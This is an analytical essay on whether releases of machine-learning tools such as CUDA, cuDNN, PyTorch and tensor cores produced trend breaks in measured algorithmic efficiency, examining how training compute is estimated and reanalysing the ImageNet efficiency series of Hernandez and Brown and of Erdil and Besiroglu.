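# Trend breaks in algorithmic progress around machine learning tooling releases

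## Algorithmic efficiency, tooling releases and what counts as a trend break

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods researchers use to train models, as distinct from growth in computing power and datasets. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result as an older one. Since 2020, several groups have estimated its rate, mostly for image classification and text prediction.

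Machine learning tools changed a great deal over the years these estimates cover. A tooling release is the dated public release of a framework, library, compiler or chip that researchers use to build and run models. If such releases sped up research, the measured rate of algorithmic progress might have risen after some of them. Determining whether the measurements are good enough to show such a rise takes at least as much care as determining whether one occurred.

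### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its outputs are close to the correct ones. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculated training compute for image classifiers by multiplying three numbers: the FLOP for one training image, the number of images in the dataset, and the number of passes through the dataset the network took to reach the target accuracy. A network that takes 3 billion FLOP per image, on a million images, for 30 passes, uses 9 × 10^16 FLOP. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues,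 2024) uses a common shortcut in which training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

A FLOP total is an amount of work, while the FLOP per second that chip makers advertise is a speed. A chip that sustains 10^14 FLOP per second would finish training that language model in about 14 days. A chip twice as fast would take about seven days, but the training compute would be the same.

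An algorithm becomes more efficient when it achieves the same result with less computation. Suppose that in 2015 a network reaches 80% accuracy on a set of images after 10^18 FLOP of training, and in 2016 a redesigned network reaches the same accuracy after 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled, because the redesigned network needed half the FLOP. Ho and colleagues use this convention when they call one algorithm two times better than another.

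Accuracy alone is a poor measure of algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that papers mostly report new records and ignore the compute used to reach them, so readers can't tell whether a record came from a better method or a bigger training run. Percentage points are also hard to compare. Going from 89% to 94% doesn't quite halve the errors, while going from 94.99% to 99.99%, also a gain of five points, cuts them about 500-fold. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance avoids this problem, but it requires choosing that level.

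The same idea can be used to measure a single invention. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to increase under the old method to give the same improvement. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

### Effective compute and doubling time

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a laboratory trains with four times as many FLOP as it did three years ago, and its algorithms have become eight times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 32-fold. In a post that accompanied Hernandez and Brown's paper, OpenAI, where both then worked, compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP in 2019 achieved more than a FLOP in 2012.

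The comparison with price statistics is helpful, but it makes effective compute seem slightly easier to measure than it is. Price statisticians can look up what bread cost in 2012, but often nobody observed the corresponding fact about effective compute. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by imagining that someone scaled up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they matched the models of 2018. For the largest models, nobody ran that experiment or could have afforded to. Effective compute is therefore partly an estimate of what would have happened, and it depends on assumptions about how the old methods would have scaled.

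The doubling time is the time in which better algorithms double effective compute, which is also the time in which they halve the compute needed for fixed performance. With a doubling time of T months, efficiency grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/T).

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, which is about 2.8 for T = 8. A yearly growth factor of f corresponds to a doubling time of 12 / log₂(f) months.

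| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly factor | Compute needed a year later for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.50 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 16 months | 0.75 | 1.7 | 59% |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 9 months | 1.33 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 8 months | 1.50 | 2.8 | 35% |
| 6 months | 2.00 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 4 months | 3.00 | 8.0 | 12.5% |

The published central estimates fall inside this range. Hernandez and Brown estimated 16 months for image classification, the research institute Epoch AI later estimated nine months for the same task, and Ho and colleagues estimated about eight months for language models.

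Doubling times can be misleading as a measure of acceleration, because equal cuts in months are not equal changes in speed. Shortening the doubling time from 24 months to 18 adds a sixth of a doubling per year, while shortening it from 12 months to 6 adds a whole one. Doublings per year are therefore a better unit for detecting changes in the rate of progress.

### Trend breaks and level shifts

A quantity that doubles every twelve months forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, because each doubling takes up the same height. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate, which changes the slope of the line from that date on. A level shift is a one-time jump after which the old growth rate resumes, so the line continues higher up, parallel to its earlier path.

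Here is an invented case. Efficiency doubles every year, and a new library comes out shortly after the measurement for year 2.

| Year | No effect | Level shift | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 |

In the level-shift column, the library produced only one extra doubling, while in the trend-break column it permanently cut the doubling time from twelve months to six. The two columns are equal at year 3, but differ by a factor of 2 at year 4 and a factor of 8 at year 6. So we can't tell the two apart using measurements from the first year after a release, however precise they are.

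A level shift can also easily be mistaken for a lasting acceleration. In the level-shift column, efficiency rises from 4 in year 2 to 128 in year 6. That is five doublings in four years, or an average doubling time of 9.6 months, compared with twelve months before the release, which looks like a modest lasting acceleration. But measured from year 3, the doubling time is twelve months again, so the whole apparent speed-up comes from the single step before then.

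Slow adoption makes a one-time gain harder to distinguish from a trend break. Suppose the library offers a one-time gain of a factor of 8, or three doublings, and researchers adopt it gradually, so that one extra doubling arrives in each of years 3, 4 and 5. The series then runs 1, 2, 4, 16, 64, 256, 512. It matches the trend-break column through year 5 and returns to the old rate only in year 6. Showing that a change is "lasting", as the definition of a trend break requires, therefore takes data from well after the release, when other releases have usually arrived too.

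Whether a new tool should produce a level shift or a trend break depends on what it does. A tool that cuts the cost of every training run once, by the same proportion, should produce a level shift if the measure captures the saving. A tool that shortens the time between having an idea and testing it could produce a trend break, since researchers would test more ideas every year from then on. But the growth rate rises only if testing more ideas yields more improvement. The effect could be small if most of the extra ideas are ones that researchers had rightly given low priority.

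### The candidate releases

Deep learning mostly consists of a few linear algebra operations, above all multiplying large matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were designed to draw images on a screen, but they are also good at these operations. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) traces the use of GPUs for neural networks back to at least 2004, when Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung reported a nearly twenty-fold speed-up. However, programming a GPU for anything other than graphics was awkward. On 8 November 2006, the chip maker NVIDIA (2006) unveiled CUDA, which came with a C compiler, so programmers could write general computations for the chip in a language many already knew.

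With the next layer of tools, researchers no longer had to write code for the chip. Theano, a Python library from the University of Montreal, let users write a model as a mathematical expression, which it compiled for an ordinary processor or a GPU. It also worked out the gradients automatically, as Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues describe in *Theano* (2016). Training depends on the gradient, which is how the model's error changes with each parameter. Before such tools, a researcher who changed a model often had to redo the calculus by hand.

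In September 2014 NVIDIA (2014) released cuDNN, a library of tuned routines for operations common to most neural networks. According to NVIDIA's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library*, it was already part of the development version of Caffe, a framework in which the user defines a network in a text file. Many researchers would therefore have received cuDNN through an update to software they already used, and few needed to use it directly.

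The table lists these and later candidates. A dash in the last column means the year is the commonly cited one and has not been checked against a release announcement. That is probably good enough for yearly data, but a test that depends on the month would need the announcement.

| Release | Date | What it made easier | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Unveiled November 2006; public beta February 2007; version 1.0 June 2007 | Writing general-purpose programs for GPUs in C | NVIDIA; NVIDIA's release notes |
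| Theano | In development from 2008; 2010 in Dean's account | Getting gradients without deriving them; running the same code on a processor or a GPU | Al-Rfou and colleagues; Dean |
| Caffe | Early 2010s | Defining and training an image network from a text file | Dean |
| cuDNN | 8 September 2014 | Getting fast GPU routines without writing them | NVIDIA |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Running one model on phones, desktops and large clusters | Dean |
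| PyTorch | 2016; others date the public launch to January 2017 | Expressing unusual research ideas in ordinary Python | Dean for 2016; — for 2017 |
| Tensor cores with mixed precision | 2017 | Training in 16-bit arithmetic, with many more operations per second | — |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 2018 under an earlier name; 2019 under this one | Downloading and adapting trained language models with a few lines of code | — |
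| DeepSpeed | 2020 | Training models too large for the memory of one chip | — |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computing attention, a costly step in most language models, faster and with less memory | — |
| PyTorch 2.0 | 2023 | Compiling an existing PyTorch model for speed with one added line | — |
| AI coding assistants | From 2021, with the preview of GitHub Copilot | Writing and changing code of every kind | — |

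Even the well-documented entries lack a single date. CUDA has three within eight months, and the cover of the version 1.0 programming guide is dated 23 June (NVIDIA, 2007). The two dates given for Theano are two years apart, perhaps because one marks the start of development and the other marks when it first became widely known. PyTorch's date is uncertain by only a few months, but that range crosses a new year, which matters to anyone who sorts models by year of publication.

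The entries also differ in kind. Tensor cores are circuits on a chip that multiply small matrices at reduced precision. They suit training because, as Dean explains, it tolerates 16-bit numbers, while many other kinds of scientific computing need 32 or 64 bits. Hugging Face Transformers is mostly a convenience for programmers. It would be odd if releases this different all affected the trend in the same way.

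### Why past releases are worth checking

Many people in the field believe that tools speed up research. Dean, a senior vice president at Google when he wrote his essay, writes that open-source frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch let researchers try ideas quickly and build on each other's work, and so "the rate of progress in the whole field accelerates". Read literally, that predicts a trend break, not just a level shift.

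The mechanism is plausible, but Dean's evidence for it is weaker. He notes that people had downloaded TensorFlow more than fifty million times, and that researchers posted over thirty-two times as many machine-learning preprints in 2018 as in 2009. Those figures show that the field grew and used the tools, but not that its annual progress sped up by any fixed measure. Much else also changed over the period. Hernandez and Brown cite a rise in private investment in AI start-ups from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, which would have increased the number of preprints whatever frameworks researchers used.

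Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are more useful here because they have a fixed unit and cover years in which several large releases came out. They are among the few records that could be evidence against the belief that tooling releases speed up algorithmic progress. People who expect AI coding assistants to speed up AI research are making a similar argument about a newer tool. Their argument would have a precedent if progress visibly sped up after earlier tools saved researchers weeks of programming. If it didn't, they would need to explain why coding assistants are different, or why earlier speedups wouldn't appear in the estimates.

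Hernandez and Brown cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the steady doubling in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. On this view, ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate stays constant when rising effort just offsets falling productivity. Hernandez and Brown think it likely that growing investment helped keep algorithmic progress at the rate they observed. Better tools could also have helped. A release might then have had a large effect without causing a trend break, because progress would have slowed without it.

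## How a new tool enters an efficiency estimate, or is left out of it

A new tool can affect published models in three ways. It can run the same arithmetic faster, make experiments easy enough to run that researchers try more ideas, or let researchers use an architecture (the layout of a network's layers and connections) that was too slow or too awkward to program before. One release can do all three, but they affect a series measured in FLOP very differently, partly because of how the people who compiled the series worked out training compute.

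### Two ways of estimating training compute

Most papers don't state how much compute a training run used, so anyone building a dataset has to estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the source of the nine-month estimate for image classification, describes two methods in an appendix.

One is to count operations. A forward pass computes the network's output for one example. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic. So

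training compute = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples × passes through the data.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = training time in seconds × number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always below 1, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. When Erdil and Besiroglu couldn't derive utilisation for a model, they often assumed 0.3.

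Both methods come from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which suggests assuming a utilisation of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. Actual utilisation varies widely. The guide cites 0.25 for GPT-3 and 0.565 for Google's LaMDA, and Epoch AI measured values between 0.3 and 0.75 for most architectures. The guide therefore recommends counting operations wherever a paper gives enough detail. For the few models that allowed both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

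### When the same arithmetic runs faster

The two methods give different answers when a library raises utilisation. The guide uses the example of Image GPT, an OpenAI model that took about 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100, which has a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 0.3, this is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Suppose the true utilisation was only 0.2 and a new library raises it to 0.4. The researchers can either do more training in the same chip time or repeat the original run in half the time.

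| Case | Chip-days | True utilisation | FLOP by counting operations | FLOP from GPU time, assuming 0.3 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the library | 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | Baseline |
| After, same chip time | 2,500 | 0.4 | 10.8 × 10^21 | 8.1 × 10^21 | Better |
| After, same training run | 1,250 | 0.4 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 4.05 × 10^21 | Same |

Counting operations shows no algorithmic gain, whether chip time or the training run is held fixed. If chip time is fixed, the operation count doubles, and the model improves because it received twice as much compute. If the training run is fixed, neither the count nor the performance changes.

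The GPU-time method, with utilisation fixed at 0.3, shows a twofold algorithmic gain in both cases. If chip time stays the same, recorded compute remains 8.1 × 10^21 while the model gets better, so the improvement looks as if it came from a better algorithm. If the training run stays the same, recorded compute halves and performance doesn't change, which looks like a doubling of efficiency. At Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate, this one library would be counted as nine months of algorithmic progress.

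The invented numbers aren't extreme. In a series that assumed a utilisation of 0.3 for both GPT-3 and LaMDA, LaMDA would gain a factor of about 2.3 on GPT-3 from the assumption alone. If every laboratory adopts the library at the same time and utilisation jumps once, the error is a level shift. If utilisation rises gradually over several years, the error adds a little to the growth rate over that period. Epoch AI's guide reports that utilisation at top laboratories was improving rapidly, so a gradual rise is a real concern for language models.

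Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes a better practice. When a paper doesn't report utilisation, the compilers now estimate it from comparable models of the same period, typically at 0.3 to 0.5 for large distributed runs. This should remove most of the error if the comparable models used similar tools, but the estimate would still be off for a laboratory that adopted a library unusually early or late.

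The GPU-time method has a similar problem with number formats. A chip's peak speed depends on whether it works in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and papers often omit the format. Among chips in papers from 2018, the guide gives average peaks of 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit and 9.4 × 10^12 for 32-bit, a factor of nearly 12. The guide suggests assuming 32-bit for work before 2019, and 16-bit for big models from companies, which have engineers to optimise the run. For everyone else it recommends going by the framework's default settings, since most of the PhD students its writers asked had not actively tried to optimise their runs.

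These rules are sensible, but they depend on dates. If an estimator switches to the 16-bit peak for models that trained in 32-bit, recorded compute jumps and the models look inefficient. The opposite mistake makes them look efficient. Either mistake could create a step in the series at about the time 16-bit tools spread, even if no algorithms changed. Counting operations avoids this problem, because Epoch AI's database counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

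A library that only speeds up arithmetic should leave algorithmic efficiency unchanged in a well-measured FLOP series. It may still add to growth in physical compute in that series, because researchers who get more FLOP from the same chips may train bigger models. A faster library directly improves results on benchmarks that measure time or cost.

### Old models on new software

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations, in which someone later rewrites and retrains a published model, partly to keep tooling gains out of their data. Someone re-implementing a model might unknowingly benefit from newer high-level libraries and compilers, and from improvements to cuDNN and to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library. They also found the reported performance of re-implementations unreliable.

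Erdil and Besiroglu also use this point against the earlier OpenAI estimate. Hernandez and Brown measured progress mostly by retraining old and new architectures with modern code, largely PyTorch's example models. Their baseline, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, therefore ran on much better software than its inventors had. If better software is part of algorithmic progress, the retrained AlexNet already included some of that progress. The measured gap between AlexNet and its successors would then be too small, and the 16-month doubling time too long. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one of two reasons why their own estimate is faster. The other is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target.

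In seconds, the argument would be right. In FLOP it mostly fails.

 

For their count, Hernandez and Brown used a PyTorch add-on to calculate the FLOP per image from the network's structure. A faster convolution routine changes neither that figure nor the number of images or passes. They say they don't account for lower precision, better GPU utilisation or improved low-level routines. Even a routine that reached the same answer with fewer operations would probably not change the count, which is based on the architecture rather than on the operations the chip performed.

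Erdil and Besiroglu's dataset should also mostly leave out speed gains from libraries such as cuDNN. They write that they estimate compute from architecture, dataset size and number of passes, which is operation counting. cuDNN could raise their measured algorithmic progress only through models whose compute they inferred from GPU time with an assumed utilisation. If one counted faster libraries as algorithmic progress, the amount recorded would therefore depend on which papers reported chip time.

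Part of the argument still holds, because software can change how many passes a network needs. Hernandez and Brown understood that their version of AlexNet had a better initialisation (the starting parameter values) than the original. That would help AlexNet reach the target sooner and make later progress look smaller, as Erdil and Besiroglu claim.

Another setting, the learning rate schedule, had the opposite effect. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and many of the newer models at first reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly the 31st pass through the data, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold and made no meaningful difference to final accuracy. It's hard to say whether the net bias is upward or downward, but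 the tooling gains that a FLOP count can capture are those from defaults and recipes that come with a framework and reduce the number of passes needed.

A better reason to exclude re-implementations when looking for trend breaks is that running every model on the same software cancels any benefit that old and new models share. This helps when comparing architectures, but it also removes some of the tooling effects. Results from original papers reflect the software and training recipes of their day, so the effect of better defaults can at least appear around the time those defaults spread.

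### When experiments become cheaper

Suppose a framework cuts the time to code and test an idea from two weeks to two days. Researchers test more ideas and eventually find a method that reaches the target accuracy with fewer FLOP. Both ways of estimating compute would pick up that saving. A FLOP series records all of it as algorithmic progress on the date of the new method, and nothing in the data connects it to the framework.

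The estimates also leave out the compute used to search for better methods. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, and Epoch AI's guide advises against counting the runs researchers use to tweak a system, partly because papers seldom report them. A tool that halves the compute used in those earlier runs therefore doesn't change the series until the runs produce a better method.

The designers of EfficientNet, the most efficient model in Hernandez and Brown's image series, relied heavily on architecture search, in which a program tries out many candidate networks. At AlexNet's level of accuracy, EfficientNet was 1.8 times as efficient as the previous record-holder, not counting the compute spent on the search. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude models that involve architecture search from their image series because they expect such models to scale differently. A tool that reduced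 the compute needed for these searches could therefore have affected Hernandez and Brown's series without directly affecting Erdil and Besiroglu's.

Some improvements reduce only the number of trial runs. Hernandez and Brown point out that certain methods let a network train well under a wider range of settings, so researchers need much less tuning. If the final run uses as much compute as before, the efficiency estimate shows no gain.

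OpenAI notes that efficiency gains let researchers run more experiments for the same time and money. A library that speeds up arithmetic does the same, so a release that is not reflected in an operation count in its first year might still contribute to recorded progress two or three years later.

The shape of that later progress depends on how quickly returns to experiments diminish. Suppose efficiency doubles whenever the total number of experiments ever run doubles, and that this total doubles every year. A library then lets researchers run twice as many experiments from now on. After one year the total is 1.5 times what it would have been, after two years 1.75 times, and it gradually approaches twice. Efficiency gains one extra doubling and then grows at its old rate, so the library produces a slow level shift. If every experiment instead had the same chance of a given percentage gain,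 running twice as many would permanently double the growth rate, which would be a trend break. The evidence that ideas get harder to find makes the first assumption look more realistic, though real returns probably lie somewhere between the two.

### When an architecture becomes practical

Some methods become widely used only once suitable tools exist. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a network, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, the type that later dominated image classification, but neural networks took about three more decades to gain wide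 acceptance.

Hooker blames much of the delay on general-purpose processors, which are bad at large matrix multiplications because data has to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. GPUs largely removed this bottleneck. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to classify cats, and a year later, by Hooker's account, another paper reported solving the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

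That comparison counts machines, not FLOP. The second system may have done about as much arithmetic as the first, and if so, an operation count would show little or no gain. GPUs mattered for FLOP-based estimates mainly because they changed which networks were practical to train. If a network that GPUs made practical reaches the target with fewer FLOP, the series records an algorithmic gain on that network's date.

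An efficiency series with a fixed accuracy target leaves out a new tool if the networks it makes practical need more FLOP than earlier ones to reach that target. In Hernandez and Brown's data, VGG-11, a later and deeper network than AlexNet, took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher. A tool that made networks like VGG-11 practical would therefore not affect their estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu's method could give such a network some credit because it relates accuracy to compute and date across many models.

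Existing hardware shaped the design of GoogLeNet, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet. Its designers wanted a sparse network, with many connections missing, but looked for a version that could use dense matrix operations because the hardware handled those well. OpenAI dates GoogLeNet to 17 September 2014, nine days after NVIDIA released cuDNN. That is too soon for the public release to have influenced the design, so an analyst who matched gains to the nearest release would wrongly credit cuDNN.

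The largest gain of this kind probably predates both image series. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing hardware and software together, describes AlexNet as the tipping point for deep learning on GPUs. Both image estimates use AlexNet as their baseline, and Hernandez and Brown do not try to quantify the progress that AlexNet itself represented.

Hooker's evidence is historical. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how much current software depends on the chip it runs on. They sampled 63 to 65 functions each from TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, a newer framework designed with Google's TPU chips in mind. The sample combined the 20 most-used functions with random picks from every level of popularity. They ran the frameworks' own tests for each function on a GPU and a TPU, and timed the functions that worked on both.

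| Framework | Functions failing partly or fully on the GPU | Failing partly or fully on the TPU | Slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

On the TPU, 81.4% of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long. The function for two-dimensional convolution, the central operation in most image networks, took only about 1.5 times as long (67 milliseconds against 46), but the sorting function took about 6,000 times as long. A researcher could have switched chips with little loss of speed if their idea relied on convolutions, but might have given up if it relied on sorting.

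PyTorch's 20 most-used functions failed on the TPU slightly more often than its functions overall, 46% against 44%. Lack of support therefore seems more haphazard than it would be if toolmakers simply favored popular operations.

The timings also exaggerate what a researcher would experience. Mince and colleagues tested short functions, whereas a real training run lasts for hours or weeks, so fixed overhead such as compiling code and moving data can take up a smaller share of the time. Some failures were also mild. About a fifth of those in TensorFlow and PyTorch came from the TPU's lower numerical precision, which can break a test's assertions. The study shows that a method can depend heavily on its tools, but it doesn't measure how much any particular release helped, because it compares chips at a single point in time.

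A FLOP count would miss these differences, because sorting a given list takes the same nominal number of operations on either chip. It would also miss the ideas that slow tools discouraged. Hooker discusses capsule networks, an image architecture designed to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts fit into wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* raises a similar worry that text diffusion models may be losing out to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because current chips suit Transformers better.

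Nobody knows whether either architecture would have done better on hardware that suited it, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to model. If a future tool made capsule networks fast and they turned out to be efficient, a FLOP series would show a sudden algorithmic gain from an idea that researchers had published years earlier.

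## The ImageNet estimates and their assumption of a constant rate

Both published estimates for image classification use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has 1.28 million images. Hernandez and Brown fixed an accuracy target and measured how much computation successive networks needed to reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve to the published results of many networks. To look for the effect of a tooling release, one would want a separate rate of progress for each year or two. Hernandez and Brown made too few measurements to estimate such rates, and Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate for the whole period.

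### Six record-holders

Hernandez and Brown set a target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level AlexNet reached when they retrained it. An answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. They trained 15 networks themselves and got the figures for another, EfficientNet, from its designers. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training data to reach the target, and EfficientNet needed four.

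Only six of the 16 networks ever held the record for least compute. The table combines the compute figures in the paper's appendix with the dates in OpenAI's post.

| Network | Date | Passes through the data | Billion FLOP per image, forward pass | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Gain on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 17 September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 4.3 |
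| MobileNet | 17 April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 3 July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 30 June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 28 May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The 44-fold fall over seven years is the main result. A straight line through the six points on a logarithmic chart gives a doubling time of 15.8 months, which matches the published figure of 16 months.

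Six records leave five intervals, and each interval has its own rate.

| Interval | Length | Fall in compute | Doublings per year | Tooling releases in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GoogLeNet | 27.5 months | 4.3-fold | 0.92 | cuDNN, nine days before the end |
| GoogLeNet to MobileNet | 31 months | 2.6-fold | 0.52 | TensorFlow (2015); PyTorch (2016 or January 2017) |
| MobileNet to ShuffleNet | 2.5 months | 1.9-fold | 4.2 | Possibly tensor cores (2017) |
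| ShuffleNet to ShuffleNet v2 | 12 months | 1.2-fold | 0.26 | Possibly tensor cores (2017) |
| ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet | 11 months | 1.8-fold | 0.93 | Hugging Face Transformers, under its earlier name (2018) |

The ImageNet estimates give only weak support to the idea that PyTorch sped up research. Progress was slow from 2014 to early 2017, and the record then fell twice within six months of PyTorch's release. But the rate of 4.2 doublings per year comes from two papers that happened to appear eleven weeks apart, and the following year was the slowest of all.

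The estimated change in rate depends more on where we split the series than on any of the releases. If we split it at MobileNet, the rate rises from 0.71 to 0.95 doublings per year, a speed-up of a third. If we split it at ShuffleNet, eleven weeks later, the rate falls from 0.86 to 0.58, a slowdown of a third. MobileNet is worse than the fitted trend by a factor of 1.3, and ShuffleNet is better by the same factor. None of the other four models is further from the trend, so there is little deviation for a tooling release to explain.

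A wish to run networks on phones could also explain the two records of 2017, whatever framework the designers used. The titles of both papers describe networks for mobile devices, where the number of operations per image matters a great deal. ShuffleNet needed more than twice as many passes as MobileNet, but it took the record because each image required a quarter as many operations.

The estimated rate for the first interval depends on how long AlexNet's inventors chose to train it in 2012. Hernandez and Brown trained it for 90 passes, as the inventors had, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If the inventors had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The rate up to GoogLeNet would have been 0.69 doublings per year instead of 0.92, and the apparent speed-up at MobileNet in 2017 would have been more than a half instead of a third.

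(The dates aren't exact either. OpenAI gives 30 June 2018 for ShuffleNet v2, but the preprint it links to is from July. The error is harmless in a seven-year average and less so in an interval of eleven months.)

### Progress that arrives late

Researchers published ResNet, DenseNet and several other well-known designs in 2015 and 2016, during the 31 months without a new record. All of them took more compute than GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 took nearly twice as much, although its PyTorch version reached a final top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 89.5% for the PyTorch version of GoogLeNet. Its designers were aiming for high final accuracy rather than trying to reach AlexNet's level with less compute.

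The series can record a method long after its invention. Batch normalisation, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, appeared in 2015. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction in the FLOP needed to reach the accuracy of Inception, the design family that includes GoogLeNet. But no network with batch normalisation set the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute until MobileNet in April 2017. If a framework had helped someone find batch normalisation, the gain would have appeared in the series two years late, and an analyst would probably have credited a newer framework.

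The paper's other tasks can't show whether the rate of progress changed. For translation, the paper compares an older system with a newer one at two levels of quality, and for the games Go and Dota it makes one comparison each. Each comparison gives a rate from two measurements, but showing a change of rate takes at least three.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's model

Erdil and Besiroglu avoid having to pick a single target. Their data cover 124 models tested on ImageNet, with at most three from any one paper. The measure of performance is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's single best guess. They model it as a product of two terms:

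P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a₀ + a₁ × (year − 2012) + a₂ × ln(compute)

D = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2012) + b₂ × ln(data)

Here P is accuracy and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The compute and data inputs are multiples of what AlexNet used, which they put at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. The model adds random noise to the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), so that accuracy can't go above 100%.

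Because the two terms are multiplied, either can limit accuracy. With unlimited compute, σ(C) approaches 1 and accuracy can rise no higher than σ(D). The authors chose this form partly because it behaves much like the scaling laws that other researchers had fitted to language models, in which error falls as a power of the resources used.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
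| a₀ | Starting level, compute term | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| a₁ | Yearly trend in the use of compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| a₂ | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| b₀ | Starting level, data term | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| b₁ | Yearly trend in the use of data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| b₂ | Effect of more data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet in 2012, the year and both logarithms contribute zero, so C = 0.889 and D = 1.783. The two logistic terms are then 0.71 and 0.86, and predicted accuracy is 61%, close to the 63% AlexNet achieved. For a network from 2017 with the same compute and data, C rises by five times 0.159 and D by five times 0.019. The terms become 0.84 and 0.87, and predicted accuracy is 73%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the compute term, and the interval for b₁ includes zero. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that better algorithms mainly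 make compute more effective, rather than data.

The doubling time follows from asking how long the yearly trend takes to do the work of twice the compute. The answer is

ln(2) × a₂ / a₁ years,

or about 8.1 months at the estimates in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu report the average from bootstrapping, which means refitting the model many times to random resamples of the data. That average is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. In doublings per year, the interval runs from 0.47 to 3.4, a sevenfold range. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the work.

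Even a constant rate took some effort to estimate. Several different sets of coefficients fit the data about equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the resamples one of the alternative sets fit best. The estimation also needed a statistical prior to pull the coefficients towards zero, because without one the data terms took unrealistic values in about 5% of the simulated datasets. The model has seven parameters, including the size of the noise. A model with a break would need at least one more, and possibly another for the date of the break.

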